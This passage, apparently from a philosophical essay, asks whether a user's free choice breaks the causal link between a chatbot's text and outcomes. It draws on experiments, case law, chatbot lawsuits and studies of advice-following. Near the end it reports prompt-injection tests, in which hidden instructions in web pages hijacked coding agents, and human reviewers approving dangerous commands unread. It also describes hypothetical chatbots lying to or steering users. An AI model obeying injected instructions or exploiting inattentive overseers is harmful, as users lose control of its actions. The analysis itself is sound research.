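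A defender of the premise could object that participants had only one scale for causality, and that a scale from 0 to 100 invites partial answers. Someone who thought that the AI had given Henry a reason to rob the bank, without causing the robbery in Hart and Honoré's narrow sense, might have used that scale to record the thought. This objection is fair, but anyone who makes it must accept that people see a connection between the AI and the robbery that Henry's choice does not remove.

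The stories also differ in more than who chose the crime. An AI that tells Henry to rob a bank breaks a rule and intends the robbery, while one that tells him to make money does neither. The wording reinforces this difference by calling the AI that names the crime "rogue" and the Henry who names it a "malicious" user, descriptions that don't appear when the instruction is only to make money. The results with the pens suggest that these differences could lower the rating of an instructor who only says to make money, even if the other party's choice had no effect.

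Another of Carro and Lagnado's studies divides the AI into a language model, which plans, and a software tool, which carries out the plan. Henry asks only for money, and the model works out that this means hacking and directs the tool to do it. Participants rated the model 69 for causality, the tool 78 and Henry 25. The model's rating was about 10 points below the tool's, whereas the AI that told Henry to rob the bank was rated 28 points below him. The two stories aren't perfectly matched, but the comparison suggests that people discount a system's words more when a human carries them out than when a machine does.

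People don't always treat causality as a fixed amount to share out. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had failed to test the AI properly, participants rated the developer 82 for causality. Henry's rating fell from 51 to 38, while the AI's hardly changed. The savings case also involves a developer, though the woman never deals with one.

### From robbing a bank to taking advice

In the savings case, the chatbot recommends a fund but doesn't order anyone to buy it, and nobody commits a crime. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) studied a situation closer to this one in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* They had real people make a selfish or generous choice. Some first read advice from a human or an AI urging them to be selfish or generous, and others read none. Other participants then judged these decision-makers and could give up some of their own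 money to punish them.

Evaluators punished selfish choices far more than generous ones. They were more lenient towards selfish people who had been advised to be selfish, and harsher towards those who had ignored advice to be generous, than towards those who had received no advice. They also held selfish people more responsible when the advice they followed came from an AI rather than a human, but did not punish them more. Evaluators evidently thought the advice mattered, even though the decision-makers were free to ignore it. However, Leib and colleagues measured responsibility and punishment, not causality, and selfishness still breaks a norm.

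Buying F breaks no norm, so there is no good reason to apply the 56 or the 27 to the savings case. The pen experiment suggests that people might rate the same recommendation as more of a cause of the purchase if the company running the chatbot had forbidden it to recommend particular funds.

Inferring a model's goals from these ratings is even harder. Carro and Lagnado asked about cause, blame and foresight. They didn't ask participants to infer the AI's goal, because participants had already read that it wanted money for its campaign. That goal was the same whether or not the AI named the crime, while its causality rating fell by half. So we can infer little about the AI's goal from a low causality rating.

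In the experiments on Adam and Ben, participants gave Adam a higher causal rating when he wanted Veronica dead, so they were using what he wanted to judge what he caused. This is a problem for the intervening-choice argument, which infers what a model wants from what it causes. Anyone who relies on ordinary causal judgements to decide what the model causes may already have assumed an answer about what it wants.

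## How courts treat a free choice that comes between

Courts rarely grade causes the way a participant in an experiment can, for example by rating an adviser 56 out of 100 as a cause of a robbery. As John Gardner explains in his draft for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts in the common-law tradition, which includes England and the United States, normally ask only whether a person's contribution to a harm was substantial enough to count. If it was, that person is responsible for the whole harm, however many others contributed. A later choice that counts as a *novus actus interveniens* moves the defendant from full responsibility to none, so judges have had to decide which choices count.

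### When a later act relieves an earlier actor

Michael Moore, the author of the current *Causation in the Law* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, draws sixteen generalisations from decided cases in criminal law and in tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence). One of them lists what has to be true of a later actor before that person's act ends the defendant's liability. The later actor must:

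1. act after the defendant;
2. do something causally significant for the harm;
3. act independently of any motive that the defendant supplied;
4. be highly culpable for the harm, usually by intending it and sometimes by being reckless, but not by mere carelessness;
5. be in control of their own body, and not asleep or in shock, for example;
6. be free of coercion by threats, natural necessity or legal duty;
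7. be a responsible agent, and so not very young, insane or very drunk.

Premise 3 of the intervening-choice argument says that any free, deliberate and informed act breaks the chain of causation. This covers roughly the last three conditions but omits the third and fourth, which people who act on advice are likely to fail.

Suppose fund F collapses and the woman loses her savings. If she bought F because the chatbot recommended it, her motive came partly from the chatbot. She wanted money for her old age anyway, but the recommendation gave her a reason to choose F over other funds. She was also not culpable for the loss in Moore's sense, because she neither intended it nor acted recklessly. If she had picked F from an alphabetical list of forty funds, her motive would have been independent, but she would still have failed the fourth condition. Across the three versions of the savings case,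 only the swindler who learned from the chatbot how to impersonate someone from the fund meets all seven conditions.

The company behind the chatbot would not necessarily have to pay in the other two versions, because a court would also ask whether it owed the woman a duty of care and whether it had been at fault. But a defence that relied only on her free choice would be weaker than premise 3 suggests.

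Moore also records a maxim that no harm is too remote if the defendant intended it. Glanville Williams, a leading English scholar of criminal law, once wrote that a poisoner would not be guilty of murder if the victim choked on the poisoned pill before the poison could work. *Novus Actus and Beyond* quotes a reviewer's reply, which cites *McIntyre*. The defendant in that case kicked a man with intent to kill, and a doctor gave the injured man brandy, which went into his lungs and choked him. The court held the defendant guilty of murder.

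When courts apply this maxim, they use what the defendant wanted to decide what the defendant legally caused. It would therefore be circular to use the finding about causation as evidence of what the defendant wanted. The experiments on Adam and Ben raised the same problem for ordinary causal judgements.

### Persuaders as accomplices

Williams thought that persuading someone to do something does not cause them to do it. The Court of Appeal's *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026) reproduces a passage from his 1989 article "Finis for Novus Actus?" in which he imagines urging you to do something, telling you that it will benefit you and that it is your duty. He accepts that this may make you much more likely to do it, but denies that it causes your act in the way that heat from a stove causes the water in a kettle to boil.

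On this view, which Gardner rejects, the persuader can still be guilty, but as an accomplice. Gardner's draft attributes to the American scholar Sanford Kadish the similar view that people are responsible for a harm either because they caused it or were complicit in someone else's causing it.

Williams's doctrine that persuaders are never causes gives the intervening-choice argument less support than it needs, because he insisted on it only for deciding who is responsible. Under the doctrine, a chatbot that persuades a woman to buy F has not caused her to buy it. But according to *Novus Actus and Beyond*, Williams said that the doctrine was not "a scientific theory about the universe", since researchers obviously can study human behaviour as the subject of causal influences. He even allowed judges to consider those influences when they pass sentence. Someone trying to work out what a system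 is disposed to bring about is much closer to the researcher than to the judge, and Williams gives the researcher no reason to stop tracing causes at the woman's choice.

The category of accomplice is also narrow, because a person can be an accomplice only to a crime, and buying a fund isn't one. So in the savings case, under Williams's account, the chatbot would be neither a cause nor an accomplice, even if it had talked the woman into the purchase over several weeks. This result depends on the purchase being lawful, and its lawfulness is unrelated to how much influence the chatbot had.

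Criminal law usually requires accomplices to have meant to help or encourage the principal. A man who pays a killer, for example, wants a death and gets it through another person's free and deliberate choice. Williams and Kadish would say that he didn't cause the death, though they would accept that he wanted it.

### Choices by the person who is harmed

The leading English authority on free choices is *R v Kennedy (No 2)*, which the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, decided in 2007. *Manslaughter; Causation* (2008), a note on the case, gives the facts. A man told Kennedy he wanted something to help him sleep. Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin, gave it to him and told him to take care not to go to sleep permanently. The man injected himself and died. A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter.

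The House of Lords quashed the conviction. It held that supplying a drug that another person then freely takes is never manslaughter "in the case of a fully informed and responsible adult". Lord Bingham reasoned that the criminal law generally assumes free will and treats informed adults of sound mind as able to decide for themselves. He cited Williams's passage about the kettle and Hart and Honoré's formula, and called the principle "fundamental and not controversial". He also listed exceptions, among them people who are young or vulnerable and cases of duress, deception and mistake.

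Kennedy could not be an accomplice either, because the man who injected himself had not committed a crime by causing his own death. The case therefore left no way to hold a supplier responsible for the death.

*Kennedy* fits some of Moore's conditions better than others. The man's motive was independent, since he had asked for the drug himself, but it's odd to call him highly culpable for his own death. English judges evidently don't require all of Moore's conditions when the person who chooses is also the person harmed.

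Courts haven't always let a free choice end the defendant's responsibility. In *R v Roberts*, a man made sexual advances to a woman in his moving car, and she jumped out and was hurt. The court held him responsible because her reaction was foreseeable, and said the result would have been different if she had done something "daft". In *R v Blaue*, a man stabbed a woman who then refused a blood transfusion because of her religion, knowing that she would die without it. Her refusal was calm and considered, but the court still held him responsible for her death, reasoning that attackers must take their victims as they find them, including their beliefs.

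*Novus Actus and Beyond* observes that these results fit poorly with a test that asks only whether the later act was free, deliberate and informed. Under that test, a considered refusal of treatment should do more to relieve the attacker of liability than a hasty leap from a car. The paper suggests that pressure may explain why *Kennedy* was decided differently. Roberts and Blaue each forced a woman to react somehow, while Kennedy put no pressure on the man who took the drug.

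In another of the article's examples, the later actor is a police officer, not the victim. A suspect uses a hostage as a human shield, and the officer shoots at the suspect and kills the hostage. Courts have treated the officer's shot as voluntary enough to support a civil negligence claim and have still held the suspect criminally responsible for the death. Moore's third and sixth conditions explain this more easily than premise 3 does, because the suspect gave the officer a motive to shoot and the officer may have had a duty to respond.

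A chatbot's recommendation falls between these cases. The chatbot supplies part of the other person's motive, as Roberts did, but like Kennedy it puts no pressure on that person. The woman's purchase therefore more closely resembles the choice in *Kennedy* if pressure is what matters, and the leap from the car if the source of the motive is.

*R v Wallace* (2018) shows how hard these distinctions can be to apply when the choice comes much later. Wallace threw acid over her former partner while he slept, leaving him disfigured, disabled and in constant pain. Long afterwards, he moved to a hospital in Belgium and asked for euthanasia. Doctors there confirmed that he was of sound mind, that his request was voluntary and well considered, and that nothing could relieve his suffering, and then ended his life, as Belgian law allowed.

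The trial judge thought that these choices broke the chain of causation and ruled that Wallace had no murder charge to answer. The Court of Appeal disagreed and told the judge to ask the jury whether, at the time of the attack, it was reasonably foreseeable that the man would take his own life because of his injuries. The jury did not convict Wallace of murder but convicted her of a lesser offence, for which she received a life sentence with a minimum term of twelve years. English juries give no reasons, so the verdict settles little about the doctrine. But the Court of Appeal was willing to let a jury find that Wallace caused the man's death even though it followed his own fully deliberate request.

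Three years later, in *R v Rebelo*, the Court of Appeal (2021) heard a man's appeal against his conviction over the death of a woman who had taken a dangerous chemical. It approved a direction to the jury that if her decision was, or might have been, "fully free, voluntary and informed", her own choice caused her death and the man "had only set the scene". The prosecution therefore had to rule out a free choice, and a jury that was unsure had to acquit. A finding that someone didn't legally cause a death can therefore mean only that the prosecution left a doubt about the victim's state of mind.

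### A secret wish that someone will choose badly

None of these cases settled what happens when the earlier actor secretly hopes the other person will make a fatal choice. That question arose in the case of Benjamin Field, and the English courts took seven years to answer it.

Peter Farquhar, a retired teacher, believed that he and Field were in a loving relationship, and he changed his will in Field's favour. In October 2015, Farquhar's cleaner found him dead at home. A combination of whisky and a prescribed sedative had probably killed him. Field's journal contained an entry that prosecutors described as a plan for murder.

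At his trial in 2019, Field said he had left the whisky as a temptation and gone away. The prosecution said Field was there and gave it to Farquhar. On either account, Farquhar knew he was drinking whisky and did so willingly. The judge told the jury that if Field had given Farquhar the whisky in order to kill him, they could find that this was a cause of death, unless Farquhar knew what Field intended. The jury convicted Field of murder.

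In 2021 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction by comparing Farquhar to a weak swimmer whose false friend encourages him to go into the sea. The friend promises to help if anything goes wrong, but does not intend to. The swimmer's choice is uninformed because the swim is more dangerous than he realizes. The court thought Farquhar was in a similar position, since he believed he was drinking with someone who would look after him.

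The Court of Appeal heard the case again in 2026 and rejected this comparison. The swimmer enters the water because of the promise, but nothing suggested that Farquhar felt he was in danger or drank because he expected Field to help him. Field had deceived him ruthlessly, but the trial judge had never asked the jury whether Farquhar drank because of the deception. The court's summary, *Benjamin Field and The King* (2026), states that Field's secret intention "did not change the act". The court quashed the conviction and sent the case to the Supreme Court, which has replaced the House of Lords as the country's highest court.

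The UK Supreme Court's pre-hearing case summary, *R v Field* (2026), lists whether to reconsider *Kennedy* among the issues. In December 2026 the justices unanimously held that *Kennedy* remains good law, according to Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case* (2026). A decision to drink alcohol or take a drug does not become uninformed merely because the supplier secretly intends it to be fatal. Maskery's *Benjamin Field to face retrial for murder of Peter Farquhar* (2026) reports that Field now faces a retrial. The Court of Appeal had noted that prosecutors would have a straightforward case of murder if they could prove that Field gave Farquhar the sedative secretly, intending him to drink alcohol and die, because Farquhar would not have known what he was taking.

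In cases about advice, this distinction separates an adviser's hidden purpose from a false belief about the thing chosen. Suppose a company has trained its chatbot to steer people towards F because F pays the company a fee. If everything the chatbot tells the woman about F is true, the reasoning in *Field* implies that her ignorance of this purpose doesn't by itself make her choice uninformed. But if the chatbot promises to watch the market and warn her before F falls, and it can't, she is more like the swimmer, because she takes a risk she wouldn't have taken without the promise.

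*Field* also creates a serious problem for the intervening-choice argument. Kennedy was charged with manslaughter, not murder, and had warned the other man to be careful. Field, on the first jury's finding, wanted Farquhar to die. Yet the Court of Appeal found no legally material difference between what Field did with the drink he supplied and what Kennedy did with the drug. If the rule gives the same result whether a supplier hopes for a death or warns against it, we can't infer from that result what the supplier wanted.

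The judges kept these questions apart. They wrote that, on the jury's finding, Field certainly intended that Farquhar should die from drinking the whisky. Whether this counted as an intention *to kill* him depended on whether giving him the whisky was, in law, a cause of death. So even if Farquhar's choice was free, Field intended that he should die. A defender of the intervening-choice argument could still welcome the judges' view, because it makes the intention to kill depend on a rule about causation.

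To be consistent, a defender of the argument would have to say that supplying the whisky manifested no disposition to bring about Farquhar's death, and therefore no desire for it. That is hard to believe, because the man who supplied it admitted, according to the 2021 judgment, that he wanted to increase the risk that Farquhar would die.

However, the evidence of what Field wanted came from his journal, the changed will and his own admissions, not from the fact that Farquhar drank. Someone who knew only that Field gave a friend a bottle of whisky, and that the friend drank it and died, would have had little reason to suspect Field of wanting the death. This fits the weak version of the argument, that outcomes that depend on other people's choices are poorer evidence of what someone wants.

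### When the defendant contributes only words

Kennedy and Field supplied things that other people consumed. A chatbot supplies words, and courts have dealt with those too.

In *Weld-Blundell v Stephens* (1920), Weld-Blundell had hired an accountant, Stephens, to look into a company's affairs and wrote him a letter that defamed two people connected with the company. Stephens's partner carelessly left the letter at the company's office. The manager there read it and told the two people what was in it, and they successfully sued Weld-Blundell for libel. He then sued Stephens to recover what the libel cases had cost him.

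By three votes to two, the House of Lords allowed him only nominal damages. Lord Sumner stated a general rule that even if A is at fault, he isn't responsible for an injury to C that B, "a stranger to him, deliberately chooses to do". The manager chose to pass on what he had read, and nobody had asked him to. In Hart and Honoré's terms, the partner had given the manager an opportunity but no reason to use it.

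The case therefore resembles the version of the savings case in which the chatbot answers a question and a swindler exploits the answer. It is not much like a case in which the chatbot advises a woman and she follows the advice.

Later judges have also been less willing to excuse an earlier actor just because a stranger intervened. In *Dorset Yacht Company v Home Office* (1970), which Gardner's draft discusses, young offenders in the care of a government department damaged some yachts. The department could be liable because the damage was just the sort of thing that might happen if it supervised them badly. Gardner adds that tort law doesn't divide people into principals and accomplices, so Williams's alternative category isn't available in a civil suit.

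The defendant in *Commonwealth v Carter*, a Massachusetts case, had repeatedly encouraged another person to go through with suicide. Michelle Carter was seventeen when the man, an eighteen-year-old with whom she had been exchanging messages, killed himself in 2014. Prosecutors charged her with involuntary manslaughter, and in 2017 a judge sitting without a jury convicted her.

The judge found that the man had made his own preparations but broke the "chain of self-causation" when he stopped partway through the attempt. Carter then told him to continue and did nothing to get help. The judge convicted her on that basis, not simply for her earlier messages. The state's Supreme Judicial Court had allowed the prosecution to go ahead in 2016, stressing the pressure she put on a vulnerable young man who was wavering, and it upheld the conviction in 2019.

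*Carter* shows that a court can treat words as the legal cause of what a listener does, even when the speaker is somewhere else. But it doesn't establish that ordinary persuasion is a legal cause. The Massachusetts courts thought Carter had overcome the man's will, which is close to Lord Bingham's exceptions for duress and for the vulnerable. A woman who reads one recommendation and thinks about it for a weekend is under no comparable pressure.

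### Suits over chatbots

Families have brought several civil suits for damages in the United States against companies whose chatbots their relatives used before they died. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as an intervening act that ends the liability of someone who was merely negligent, but they make exceptions, for example when the defendant had a duty to protect the person who died.

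Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in a federal court in Florida in October 2024, after the death of her fourteen-year-old son. The company runs Character.AI, a service where people talk with invented characters. She alleged that her son had become dependent on these conversations, that the company had designed the service carelessly and failed to warn of its dangers, and that this led to his suicide. On her account, his act resulted from the danger the company had created and was not an independent event that excused the company.

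The company asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to hold that the output was protected speech. In ruling on such a request, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the judge did not decide whether the chatbot caused the boy's death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and no jury decided whether the boy's own act relieved the company of responsibility.

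In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California state court in August 2025, the two sides disagree more openly about the user's act. The parents of a sixteen-year-old boy allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking and drew him away from people who could have helped. In their complaint, they call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death and said that it had directed him more than a hundred times to seek help. To the extent that his use of ChatGPT had contributed to the harm, OpenAI attributed the harm to his misuse of the product.

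The parents' position resembles the reasoning in *Roberts*, where the man was responsible because the woman reacted in a foreseeable way to a situation he had created. OpenAI's position is closer to *Kennedy*, where the person who used what the defendant supplied made the decisive choice. But *Kennedy* concerned an informed and responsible adult, and Lord Bingham made exceptions for the young and the vulnerable. The complaint and the answer each set out what one side hopes to prove, not findings about what happened.

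A third suit is closer to the savings case because it concerns advice. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in a California state court, in a case dating from October 2026. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive, and that this was effectively practising medicine without a licence.

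If the parents can prove that their daughter followed the schedule, it would be hard for OpenAI to argue that her act was independent of the text, because a patient who follows a schedule is acting on its instructions about what to do and when. Much might also depend on what she understood. Someone who believes that a dangerous schedule is safe makes a deliberate but uninformed choice. In *Kennedy* the man knew that he was taking heroin, and Lord Bingham excluded such mistakes from his rule.

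### Companies as defendants

In all three suits, the families are suing companies, not models. They complain about design, testing and warnings, which people decided on before the conversations began. A user's free choice matters because it might relieve the company of a duty to pay. A jury could decide that question without considering whether the model had any aims.

What counts as a cause in law also varies with the purpose of the rule a court is applying. Lord Bingham wrote in *Kennedy* that causation is "not a single, unvarying concept" to apply mechanically in every context. *Novus Actus and Beyond* describes an example, *R v Hughes* (2013). Hughes was driving carefully, but without a licence or insurance, when a car swerved onto his side of the road and hit his. The other driver, who was overtired and had taken heroin, died. Parliament had made it an offence to cause a death by driving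 while unlicensed or uninsured.

The Court of Appeal thought that Hughes had caused the death, because there would have been no collision if his car had not been on the road. The Supreme Court disagreed and held that he was guilty only if something about his driving was open to criticism and had contributed to the death. Otherwise, the offence would make any unlicensed driver in a fatal accident guilty of homicide, even if the accident was entirely someone else's fault.

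That is a good reason to interpret a criminal offence narrowly, because a conviction could send Hughes to prison. It doesn't apply to what a chatbot is disposed to bring about. A researcher can test whether a model steers people towards F by comparing what it writes to different people in different circumstances. If the model keeps changing its arguments until each person buys, this is evidence about its aims, whether or not a court would hold its maker liable for the buyers' losses.

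## Which readers choose freely, deliberately and with knowledge

Premise 4 of the intervening-choice argument is that a chatbot's text affects the world only through free, deliberate and informed human acts. The woman in the savings case fits this description well. But asking AI for advice about money is now very common, as MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* reports, and many of the people who do it are presumably less careful than she was.

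### Pressure, haste and falsehood

An act isn't free if it results from duress or, as the notes from MIT OpenCourseWare add, from a predicament that the earlier actor created. In *Kennedy*, Lord Bingham also made exceptions for the young and the vulnerable. Suppose the woman's husband died a month ago. She barely sleeps, and she asks the chatbot about everything, even what to eat and whether to answer the phone. It recommends F, and she buys it because she no longer trusts herself to decide anything alone. Nobody has threatened her, but a court might well doubt that her choice was free. It would doubt this more if she were a child, like the users in two of the suits over chatbots.

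"Deliberate" can mean *on purpose* or *after thinking it over*. If the woman reads the recommendation on her phone and taps "buy" ten seconds later, she buys F on purpose but without thinking it over. Hart and Honoré may have meant only "on purpose", since their formula describes someone who intends to exploit a situation, and people can form that intention in a moment. On that reading, almost everything readers do is deliberate, which supports premise 4. But this reading also makes premise 3 less attractive, because part of the appeal of stopping at the woman's choice was that she settled the matter by her own judgement, and she hardly used it in those ten seconds.

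A choice based on a falsehood is uninformed. If the chatbot falsely tells the woman that the government guarantees money in F, she can think all weekend and still not know what she is buying. The chatbot could mislead her almost as badly by leaving out that she can't withdraw her money for ten years. Nobody knows everything about a fund, so the condition can only require that she knows what matters to her decision. A hidden purpose is harder to classify, though the Court of Appeal held in *Field* that it is not enough by itself.

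A reader's choice can be more or less free, deliberate and informed, because grief, haste and ignorance can each be slight or severe. But premise 3 requires a yes-or-no answer about whether that choice broke the causal chain.

### Signs of trouble in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs that chatbots distort what people believe, value and do. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic, which makes Claude, when they did the study. The paper calls people *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values.

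Sharma and colleagues' definition of disempowerment overlaps only partly with Hart and Honoré's test. A reader with false beliefs isn't informed, and one who hands every decision to a chatbot may not be choosing freely or deliberately. But under Sharma and colleagues' definition, someone who does whatever Claude suggests isn't disempowered if the suggestions are accurate and fit that person's values.

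To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. One Claude model filtered out those that were irrelevant to the question, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious intentions. The swindler who asks how F signs up customers would therefore not appear in the results. A stronger model rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, although this is a lenient standard with only four levels.

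The ratings mostly measure *potential*, meaning that a conversation could have distorted the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe potential to distort beliefs, as when Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis.

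Sharma and colleagues looked for cases in which the harm had happened, using evidence from later in the same conversation. The main evidence of distorted actions was regret. Users said they had sent a message that Claude drafted, often to a partner or relative, and then made remarks such as "it wasn't me". The main evidence of distorted beliefs was that users had acted on something false, for example by ending a relationship or cancelling subscriptions. Distorted actions appeared in 0.018% of conversations and distorted beliefs in 0.048%. They found no distorted value judgements. They regard these figures as a lower bound, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

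The figure for beliefs is more useful for premise 4, because a person who acts on a falsehood fails the "informed" condition. Regret is a poor test of whether a choice was free, since people can regret choices they made freely and carefully, and are sometimes glad of the result when they were pressured. In fact, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion.

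These percentages are shares of all conversations, so they also don't measure the share of readers' *acts* that fail the test. About 40% of the conversations concerned software development, and many of the rest probably led to no important decision. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where people do make important decisions, the rate of moderate or severe potential was about 8%.

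### How often people follow the advice

Experiments can show more directly whether people think about what a chatbot tells them. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven reasoning problems, each with an obvious answer that is wrong. In their first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot, which Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed to give the correct answer to some problems and the obvious wrong answer to others. Participants were free to ignore the chatbot, and on nearly half the problems they didn't consult it. When they did, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong.

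Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The 79.8% probably overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves. Accuracy is a better measure of that influence. People working alone solved 45.8% of the problems, while people with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Those with access were also more confident in their answers overall.

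In another of the experiments, participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each problem whether they had been right. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports that this made them far more likely to override wrong advice, though a faulty chatbot still lowered their accuracy. Payment doesn't always make people cautious. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes an experiment that paid people for accuracy and offered advice that was usually wrong, and they still became less willing to withhold an answer.

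An experiment on pensions comes closest to the savings case. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), Choi, Kim and colleagues recruited 400 employed adults in South Korea who had to choose investments for their own workplace pensions. Each participant divided a hypothetical balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. They then saw one of two portfolios from GPT-4 models, one riskier than the other, and could revise their own.

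Of these participants, 81% made changes, and 95% of those who did so moved towards the recommendation, on average by about half the suggested amount. Comparing the two groups, Choi and colleagues estimate that 37% of the difference between the recommendations carried over into final portfolios. Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference.

These people seem to have combined the advice with their own judgement, which roughly fits premise 4. However, they had to form a judgement before they saw any advice. The woman in the savings case had never heard of F, so she had no earlier view of it.

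Readers can also be critical of an AI's reasons. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly. This is compatible with the pension result, since a bad explanation may discourage people from following a recommendation even if a good one adds little to a bare recommendation.

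The highest figures for how often people follow AI advice in everyday life are self-reported. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for twenty minutes about matters such as their health or relationships, and 75% later reported following its advice. The figure was 60% for severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*.

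People can follow advice that didn't change their decision. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first talked to ChatGPT, some to another participant, and some to nobody. People rated ChatGPT's advice as much more convincing than a human's, but the average amounts they planned to give didn't differ reliably: £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after talking to nobody. ChatGPT affirmed what the user was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers.

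If a chatbot mostly agrees with people, many who follow it are carrying out plans they already had. Premise 4 is easiest to defend in these cases, because the readers' choices may be free and deliberate. But the text may not be a but-for cause of what they do, since they might have acted the same way without it.

### From a careful reader to no reader at all

The people in these experiments had to decide on an answer, a portfolio or a donation. Many users have less to decide. Sharma and colleagues describe people who asked Claude for a "script" and sent its romantic messages word for word, sometimes along with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending. Sending the message is still a human choice, and usually a free one. The sender can read the message and knows roughly what effect it will have. But someone who returns to Claude for every reply has stopped thinking over what to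 say, so they send each message intentionally but without deliberating.

A user who clicks to approve an agent's next step does even less. Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that writes and runs programs on a user's computer, for a long time asked for permission by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users weren't reading the requests. But when Claude presented whole plans for approval, users rejected 39% of them.

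To test whether people were reading permission requests, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. At one point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. The testers may have been less careful than ordinary users because they were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also had a product to promote, because it was replacing these requests with an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands.

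A tester who approves a dangerous command without reading it acts freely and deliberately, but doesn't know what the command will do. The approval is a but-for cause of the result without being an informed choice. People reject plans often enough to suggest that they read them, so some approvals of plans are free, deliberate and informed. If a user reads an agent's plan for her savings and approves it, her choice covers the plan, but it may not cover the forty smaller requests that follow.

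Since August 2026, an AI classifier has replaced most approval clicks for new Claude Code users on individual and team plans. It reads each command and either lets it run or blocks it. Claude Code asks the user to decide only in certain cases, such as after three blocks in a row. In these sessions, a command usually runs without any human choice after Claude writes it.

Premises 3 and 4 both specify a *human* act, but a defender could drop that word and allow an AI reader to make the required choice. The AI would then need to act freely, deliberately and with knowledge. Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models represent the world but consider the evidence on their dispositions to act inconclusive. A model might therefore know what it is doing while it remains unclear whether it is choosing to do it.

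Being able to refuse is part of choosing freely, and AI readers differ in how well they refuse. Trajectory Labs, a company commissioned by Anthropic, tested whether malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other material could take over coding agents. The attacks succeeded 19% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it had full access to the computer, and never against three Claude models running with an automatic check. An agent that obeys whatever it reads is more like an instrument than a decision-maker. But a spam filter also refuses things, so to choose freely an AI reader would also have to weigh the request against aims of its own.

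A defender who accepts that an AI reader can have aims and choose freely concedes a lot, because there is then little reason to doubt that an AI writer could have aims too. Hart and Honoré's formula also excludes later actors who act in concert with the earlier one. When one copy of a model writes instructions for another copy working on the same task, the two are acting in concert if any two systems are, so even a free choice by the second copy would not break the causal chain.

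Some AI-generated text takes effect without anyone reading it. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips all permission requests. The user chose that mode before the text was generated, and an intervening choice has to come after the text, so no human decision comes between the command and its effect. The user's earlier choice may still matter a great deal for responsibility, as it does when an employer puts someone in charge of the accounts.

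So premise 4 is false as stated, because text does not reach the world *only* through free, deliberate and informed human acts. A narrower version, limited to healthy adults who read accurate advice and think about it, is plausible and may cover much of the advice chatbots give. It also covers some of the messages people copy and some of the plans they approve, but few approvals of single commands and no commands that run without a human decision. Nobody has measured these shares across all the uses of a model, but the covered share is probably shrinking. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would make the automatic check the default in most Claude apps, not just in Claude Code.

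### Why lying would count and honesty would not

Even for careful readers, the "informed" condition in the intervening-choice argument has the awkward implication that a model could keep their actions from revealing its desires by being honest with them. Suppose a chatbot could get the woman to buy F either by accurately describing F's low fees or by falsely telling her that the government guarantees it. If it lies, her choice is uninformed, so premise 3 doesn't apply. The chatbot still counts as a cause of her purchase, which can then be evidence of what the chatbot wanted. If it tells the truth, her informed choice breaks the causal chain between the chatbot and the purchase, so the purchase is no evidence of what the chatbot wanted.

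This difference makes sense in law, because a liar interferes with another person's ability to decide and ought to answer for the result, while an honest adviser respects that ability. But it makes little sense in a theory of desire. A woman might badly want her brother to stop smoking but never be willing to lie to him or pressure him. She finds the best evidence and explains it clearly, and he quits. On the strong version of the argument, his quitting cannot manifest her desire, though it could have if she had tricked him.

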